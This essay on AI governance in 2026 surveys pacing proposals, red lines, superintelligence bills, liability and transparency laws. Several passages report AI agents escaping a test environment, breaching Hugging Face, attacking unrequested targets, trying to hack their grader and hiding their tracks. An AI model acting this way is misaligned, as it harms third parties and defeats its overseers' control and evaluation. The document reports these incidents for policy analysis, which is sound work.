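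Amodei accepts that his proposal may not be enough for long. He writes that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft and would then need more aggressive rules, but he would rather not write those rules until the danger is clearer. MIRI's researchers would answer that the danger may become clear only once, in a system that has already escaped control. Neither side has a test for when AI has become more like nuclear material than aircraft.

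### Red lines

Governments could agree on a few things that AI must never do, instead of judging each model. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter published in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked them to reach such an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its signatories were over 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and staff of the leading AI companies. They wanted the red lines to be operational and robustly enforced.

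The signatories did not commit to any specific red lines. The organisers offered examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. The letter also did not specify an inspector, court or penalty. As with the later statement on superintelligence, this vagueness made the letter easier to sign but left all the difficult negotiation to governments.

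A narrow red line has political advantages. States that disagree about extinction can still agree that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons, and they give up almost nothing of value by promising not to. According to Parekh's summary of his views, Amodei considers such a ban the most feasible agreement with China. The EU's AI Act already prohibits several uses of AI.

Most of these examples concern uses of AI, where a court can punish the person who decides to do the forbidden thing. Writing a red line for the behaviour of the AI itself is much harder. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and breached the security of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small and nobody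 was hurt.

Under a law forbidding AI systems to break into other people's computers, OpenAI would have had a good defence if the offence required intent, since it had not told the agents to do this. If the company was liable regardless of intent, it would have had to pay afterwards, and that prospect might have led it to build a stronger test environment. Such a deterrent is useful when the damage is small, but punishment after a catastrophe would come too late. To prevent one, the authorities would need to know in advance which systems were likely to cross a red line, so they would need the same tests as a licensing authority.

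### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should make their models more capable at a slower rate. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He fears that without limits this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He warned that in six to twelve months a similar swarm, no better aligned but more capable, might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

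The botnet forecast is unusually specific, and as Parekh points out, we will know within a year whether it was right. METR's November estimate for Anthropic already provides some support for the claim about acceleration.

Amodei saw little point in the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, because he didn't know what anyone would do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

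MIRI wants to stop early because an early halt is easier to police, whereas Amodei wants to slow down late because researchers can learn more from models that are nearly dangerous. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them depends largely on whether lessons from today's models will hold for much more capable ones. If they don't, the extra year or two would produce methods that fail on the models where developers most need them.

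His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
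- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

None of this was binding. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but it could end the arrangement without penalty. The rest was a request to other companies and governments.

Parekh's account describes the middle of the plan, where Amodei prefers "checkpoints" that depend on what a model can do. For example, a model that could break out of the common kinds of sandbox (isolated environments for running untrusted software) would need certified alignment properties before release. He thought companies could more easily game a limit on training compute, or on their internal use of AI for AI research. Unlike a compute threshold, checkpoints would not go out of date as training methods improved, but they bring back the problem of testing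 because someone has to certify the alignment.

He considered an agreement with China to ban AI for biological weapons feasible, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement just about possible, similar to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles. He thought a full pause was unlikely any time soon. He would also keep advanced chips from China, because he thought democracies could safely slow down only while they were ahead.

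### What the companies did next

The other companies' leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown. OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model that week to strengthen its safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He said the shift towards safety would require sacrifices but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to most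 of the industry, did not agree. The US and Chinese governments left the matter to the companies.

In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Whatever the motive, a waiver would only permit the companies to restrain themselves. A statute that made all of them slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

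The government's answer came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws. President Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, but a company that breaks it currently risks only embarrassment. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the job as done. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

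### Who should set the pace?

The critic Dave Karpf thinks companies should have no part in setting their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

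Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government insists on it and threatens enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in it. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

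Anthropic's redactions to METR's report give this some support. But METR was able to tell the public about them, which an accountant paid by Enron did not do. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the June essay, Amodei asked for governments to have the power to block releases, and in the September essay he called on them to make other companies accept evaluators. But Karpf is right that requiring everyone to copy Anthropic's current practice would put very little burden on Anthropic. A better test of Amodei's seriousness is whether he supports rules that would hurt his own company.

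### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and set capability thresholds at which models need better safety measures. Parekh's later post *AI* (2026) notes that companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it.

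This closes a large gap. S.2938 defines deployment as giving people outside the developer access to a system, so a company could still use an untested model in its own research. Amodei's June proposal also focused on release. But the Hugging Face incident began in a company's own test environment, and recursive self-improvement happens almost entirely inside companies.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Amodei, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
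|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Systems trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Models above a compute threshold | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Who tests | Department of Energy, with outsiders where feasible | A government agency or authorised private bodies | Government or licensed third parties |
| What the government could block | Release by a developer that has not cooperated | Release of a model with unacceptable risks | Release and internal training |

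Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei argues that AI already helps with AI research in many harmless ways, such as writing code to filter data, but that a model that designed its successor with no human involvement would be very dangerous. A delay is a way to draw a line between the two without listing every permitted task.

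The rule would set a company back by less than the full wait, because its researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by about *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 90-day wait would therefore mean a delay of about 30 days if *s* is 1.5, and 81 days if *s* is 10. This means the rule would slow companies most when each new model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. The rule's weak point is the word "significantly", because a company could try to release a series of small improvements, none of which triggered the wait. The rule also limits the internal use of AI for AI research, and in September Amodei had considered such limits relatively easy to game.

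Anthropic is trying a shorter version now. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. By the same formula, with *s* at 1.5, this delays the company by less than five days per model. Other steps slow it down more. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety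 and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurd. He supposes that six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, humanity would gain only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows slightly when he ought to stop. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it.

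Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. His belief about safety is the most important of these reasons. If it is correct, a few extra months at the right moment could be very valuable, and it makes sense to press for a law that slows everyone. But if Häggström is right, those months matter little without a plan to stop when they end.

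Even sympathetic readers doubt that Anthropic's example will be enough. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens, but thinks the company's own standard is far too low and its success pushes others to go faster. Mowshowitz supports two legal points in Amodei's essay that would make it harder for the industry to use any new statute to protect itself. States could still pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and a company that complied with the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its negligence.

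## The case for lighter oversight

Someone can expect AI to become extremely powerful and still oppose binding limits on building it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but considers most current proposals for governing it premature. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball worried less about rogue AI than about people gradually losing control of where society is going, and warned that heavy regulation could lock in a poor outcome. He prefers several layers of technical defence and private governance, and wants governments to wait for the problems to take shape before they legislate.

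Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for lighter oversight in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while remaining tools that people controlled. A new AI method has no effect on the economy until companies build products with it and people change how they work. Factory owners took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much extra output from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, and 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

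Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, which is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about attacks, because criminals can use a new model without the reorganisation that companies need. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, so their case against firm limits depends on other arguments.

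### Uncertain risks

Supporters of prohibition often multiply the chance of extinction by the harm it would do. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this calculation because they think nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance. Insurers can estimate risk from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI researchers have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model, so they give personal judgments. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI researchers' estimate of 10% differ by a factor of 26. The effect of a ban is just as uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping AI in a few hands might make a catastrophe more likely.

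They also make the political argument that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Risk research and whistleblower protection meet this standard, but requiring a licence to build AI does not, because it would concentrate the industry without any benefit if the danger proved imaginary.

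The restraint side can reply that a government also acts on a guess when it lets companies go ahead, and that the lack of a reliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this by calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. But the astronomers knew the possible impact date, and their measurements didn't bring the asteroid closer. AI researchers learn most about dangerous systems by building systems closer to being dangerous, and nobody knows how close they are to building a dangerous one.

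The objection to precise probabilities will hold however capable AI becomes, but the case for waiting for better evidence is weaker than it was in 2025. This is partly because some of that evidence has arrived and partly because faster progress leaves less time to act on the rest.

### Regulating use

A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that harm usually depends on context that the model lacks. The developer must either deny honest customers a useful tool or let criminals use it too. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better than blocking requests, and they also stop fraudsters who write their own emails.

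Regulating use also lets each authority deal with the problems it understands. America's drug regulator already supervises medical devices, including those that contain AI. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Tests before release can miss faults that appear only in use. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

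The events of summer 2026 provide the strongest counterargument. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the AI systems that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States were still in development or testing. According to a news report they cite, the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. A law that applied only to customers' use of AI would not have covered these attacks or incidents.

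Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede much of the point in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They think the Hugging Face attack would have been prevented by known methods of AI control, which limit and monitor what an AI system can do even if it has bad goals. They want companies to adopt those methods and researchers to develop better ones, because current methods will not contain more capable agents.

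Regulating use therefore remains a good approach to fraud, medicine or hiring. It can't be all of AI policy once the most serious accidents happen inside AI companies, unless "use" includes a developer's own experiments. That broader definition would remove much of the difference between regulating use and regulating development.

### Resilience or scarcity

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, including licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on publishing weights. Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, which governments have to build before the harm occurs.

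*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that nonproliferation will delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly. Nuclear treaties work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and a hostile state can match the leading models within months. To keep capabilities scarce for longer, a government would have to control published weights, paid access to models and perhaps the publication of research. A single leak or cheaper training method could then defeat these controls, and it would do more damage if nobody had prepared for it.

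Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is software security. Programs called fuzzers find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, far faster than a person could. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but they are used mainly for defence because a company can test its own software more thoroughly than an outsider can. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less secure than this suggests. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of such systems and to reward people who report flaws. To guard against biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

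Two parts of this argument are open to doubt. AI does have a physical bottleneck, the advanced chips that a few firms make, although it is a looser one than uranium. And a delay of a few months is more useful if defenders spend it fixing vulnerable systems. If they fixed a tenth of the remaining systems each month, holding back a dangerous model for four months would let them fix about 34% before its release (1 − 0.9⁴). If more money doubled their monthly rate to a fifth, they would fix 59%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why restriction and resilience can work together. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time.

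Resilience is worth funding under almost any forecast, but it becomes a less convincing substitute for limits as AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan now think AI agents may soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible and could shift the advantage to attackers, and they call for urgent action. A hospital can restore its files after an attack, but resilience would not help after an event that kills everyone or permanently disempowers them, the outcome MIRI fears.

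The two strategies also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and wide access to AI for defenders, but acknowledge that both might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and say governments should be ready to change course. They don't specify what evidence should trigger a change, and any change would come too late for model weights that are already public.

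Resilience is also politically difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, none of which the American federal government handles well. Restricting a handful of companies is easier and more satisfying. They sensibly advise governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, but a country that never does so will lack both resilience and limits.

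### Rules that come too early

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review procedures in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

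Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do instead of any harm they have done. It forbids superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors' press release said today's models can automate research, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors might reply that they want to stop the leading companies now, but a legislator who voted for the bill to prevent a future superintelligence might not expect it to ban current systems.

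Other critics oppose such a ban whatever its wording. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, describes the bill as comprehensive government control of advanced computing. An article in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, objects that "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist." This is a poor argument, since the ban is meant to keep superintelligence from ever existing, though it is harder to define something nobody has seen.

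In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, opposes the bill because its ban on superhuman AI would be permanent unless Congress repealed it, and because the United States would be acting alone and would fall behind. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, answers the second objection by arguing that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Marcus still wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause lasting several years may be necessary. He would let companies develop more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. That requirement is demanding, so opposing this bill does not always mean supporting lighter oversight.

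Even a modest rule can become outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can write into law categories that technology is about to change. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it covers both a program that rejects claims and one that merely reads scanned forms. If it recognises only "automated" and "human" decisions, companies have less reason to try new kinds of human oversight that fall in between. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier gives the example of proposals in Utah and Washington State that would make AI companions remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore important notices along with them. Frazier wants such laws to include money for collecting evidence and a sunset clause, so that they expire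 unless legislators renew them.

Rapid progress strengthens this argument. Leading models probably reached Aguirre's training cap within about a year of his proposal. But rapid progress also makes delay more dangerous, so the argument is a better case for rules that an agency can revise quickly than for no rules. The seven-year limit in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a sunset clause of the kind Frazier recommends.

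Early rules may also protect the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Legislators usually respond by exempting small firms, but Frazier reports that startups dispute whether the exemptions spare them the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a safety problem. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This objection is serious for a licence that only two or three companies could obtain, but weaker for a rule that covers only frontier models, because very few companies can afford to train those anyway.

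### The victims of precaution

The people whom a restriction harms are often harder to identify than the victims of an accident. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep criminals from using strong encryption. It controlled exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and proposed that every system include a way for officials to read private messages. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if the restrictions had lasted, the public would lack much of the security it now depends on. Restricting AI could similarly deprive defenders of the best tools for finding security flaws, and delay medical and economic benefits.

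They do not rule out precaution. In their 2026 essay, they call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also worry that the powers governments gain from such measures would last. AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, and each new one could give governments a reason to extend their control over what people may build and publish.

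Supporters of restraint can answer that extinction, unlike a government's mistake about encryption, could not be reversed. This is a good answer if the chance of extinction is substantial, so the dispute again depends on the uncertain estimates. Higher capability does not settle it, because more capable AI makes both delays and accidents more harmful. But the second part of the test looks weaker after the summer's incidents. A company whose own agents break into other people's computers is responsible for the harm, so a rule about how it tests them does not punish a bystander.

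### Transparency and incident reports

Transparency laws are the lightest tool that supporters of lighter oversight propose. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using such models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

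New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the amended version is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires approval before training or release. Even Ball, who opposed SB 1047, an earlier, stricter California bill, supports SB 53.

Incident reporting is meant to let regulators and other companies learn from accidents while they are still small. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the RAISE Act gives 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. The law would have to cover near misses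 too for reporting to serve as an early warning.

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that dangerous behaviour will develop gradually and become visible before it does great harm. They count the 2026 incidents as support, because the agents caused little damage and hid their tracks badly. They have been right so far, but incompetent agents are the ones people catch, and a more capable agent might hide its tracks better. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the next few generations of models than about this one.

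### Principles, liability and outside evaluators

A regulator can state a goal or prescribe a method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls the first approach principle-based and the second rule-based. In the case of Hugging Face, a principle might require companies to keep AI agents under test from harming outsiders, and a rule might require the test computers to have no internet connection. An inspector can check compliance with the rule in minutes, but a company could obey it and still let agents escape through an internal network. The principle covers any route of escape, but it creates more uncertainty for companies and more work for regulators.

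Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, overseeing companies closely, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They would make rules more specific as people learn which precautions work. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety methods but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. If regulators can't judge those practices either, companies will effectively supervise themselves. Principles can also be combined with licensing, since an authority could refuse to approve a model whose developer had not met them.

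Liability leaves even more of the detail to companies. Whoever suffers harm can sue, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to find its own precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, although they had warned in 2025 that victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm and that the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent very large accidents, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay no more than a tenth of it. Insurance and higher penalties for near misses would help, but liability is weakest against the catastrophes that supporters of prohibition fear.

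Outside evaluators can find problems earlier than a court can. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

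METR's experience at Anthropic showed that the right to redact is more important than it sounds. A law could improve on this without giving anyone the power to block a model, for example by letting evaluators send an unredacted copy to a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan go some way in this direction by calling for standards for how AI companies organise themselves, so that known safety methods get used. They describe such standards as a key way to "pace the frontier", borrowing Amodei's phrase. On accidents during development, they and Amodei now disagree more about whether the government should be able to stop companies than about whether companies need outside pressure.

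### Washington and London in autumn 2026

The American administration prefers light oversight of AI. After the midterm elections, Juan Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the incoming Congress wanted tougher AI laws but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance for modest legislation that deals with the main concerns. Casar is also seeking something narrower, and in November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hopes some Republicans might support.

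The administration has been less consistent. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market, but in September's White House accord it left companies to police themselves. A sudden order like June's is more extraordinary, by Narayanan and Kapoor's test, than a licensing law would be, because a legislature can debate a law and limit it. A government that avoids legislation may end up using cruder powers in an emergency.

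The British government has also rejected a ban. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 members of the Commons and Lords, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

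## Whether a law can define what it forbids

A ban on superintelligence has to specify which systems are illegal before anyone has built one. Legislators have tried to define these systems by what they can do, by how much computation their training took, and by the data centres that supply the computation. The danger comes from what a system can do, but capability is the hardest of the three to measure. An inspector can easily measure a data centre, but the same data centre could be used to train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

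Politicians use the word "superintelligence" loosely, so a court would need a more exact definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that President Trump said in September he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

### Matching or exceeding people

Over three weeks, the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act offered several definitions of what it would ban. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September in a post on X, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes. The same day, the sponsors published a separate summary and a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Bernie Sanders's Senate office). They introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department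 of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes its text.

| Document | Superintelligence is AI that |
|---|---|
| Post on X, 3 September | is smarter than any human and can operate beyond human control |
| Press release, 3 September | surpasses human intelligence, or could overthrow governments |
| Summary, 3 September | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity |
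| Bill, 23 September | beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |

The most important change is from "match or exceed" to "exceed", which Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also reports. The summary's wording, "match or exceed", would cover AGI, which some people in the industry think they have built. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the summary's wording, he would have come close to announcing a crime, but his statement would be little evidence of one under the later wording.

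Even the later wording is hard to apply to a real model. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is one example. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid people to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that reviewers judged the model's work at least as good as the human professional's on 41.3% of the projects. Models do far better in mathematics. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, at 94% by September.

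A prosecutor using the summary's definition could argue that Fable matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, since two-fifths of a varied set of paid projects is broad by most standards. The bill's definition favours Anthropic, because Fable beat the professional on no more than 41.3% of the projects, which falls short of "most". That figure includes ties, which the index counts as successes.

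But that defence depends on comparing Fable with a professional. The published definitions don't specify whether "human" means an average adult, a trained worker or the best person alive. Most adults could not produce a saleable animation or an architect's drawing, so Fable might already beat an average adult on most of the index, though it would lose to the best person alive on most of it. The result also depends on what the court counts as a task. Mathematics is one domain, while freelance work covers dozens, and nobody has agreed on a list of all the things people do with their minds or on how to weight them.

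Whichever comparison the court chose, the answer could change quickly. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the same index, so the best score roughly doubled in about two months. A company could start training a model that was clearly legal by this test and end up with an illegal one. The summary makes this worse by including any system that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A developer could be in breach without having changed anything, simply because an outsider found a better way to connect its model to other software.

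### Severe penalties and vague words

The bill's penalties are unusually severe. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charters. Prison terms could reach 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both punishments would apply to attempts to circumvent the law as well as violations.

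Criminal penalties need a clearer definition of the offence than civil fines do. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids, and a prosecutor has to prove each part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that heard expert testimony about benchmarks could easily be left with a reasonable doubt about whether a system met the "most domains or tasks" standard.

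Some supporters of a ban think this worry is exaggerated. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024) asked whether fuzzy definitions were a problem, given that the law uses them all the time. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about a system that could end civilisation. Hernandez also expects companies to treat a vague ban as they treat tax law, staying technically legal while doing most of what it was meant to prevent.

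The comparison with tax is persuasive for a law that only imposes fines, which is what Hernandez expected, but less so for the Sanders–Casar bill. If the penalty is prison and no lawyer can say exactly where the line is, a cautious executive will stay well away from it, so vagueness might even make the ban more effective. But it would also deter people from harmless work and give wide discretion to whoever decides which companies to prosecute.

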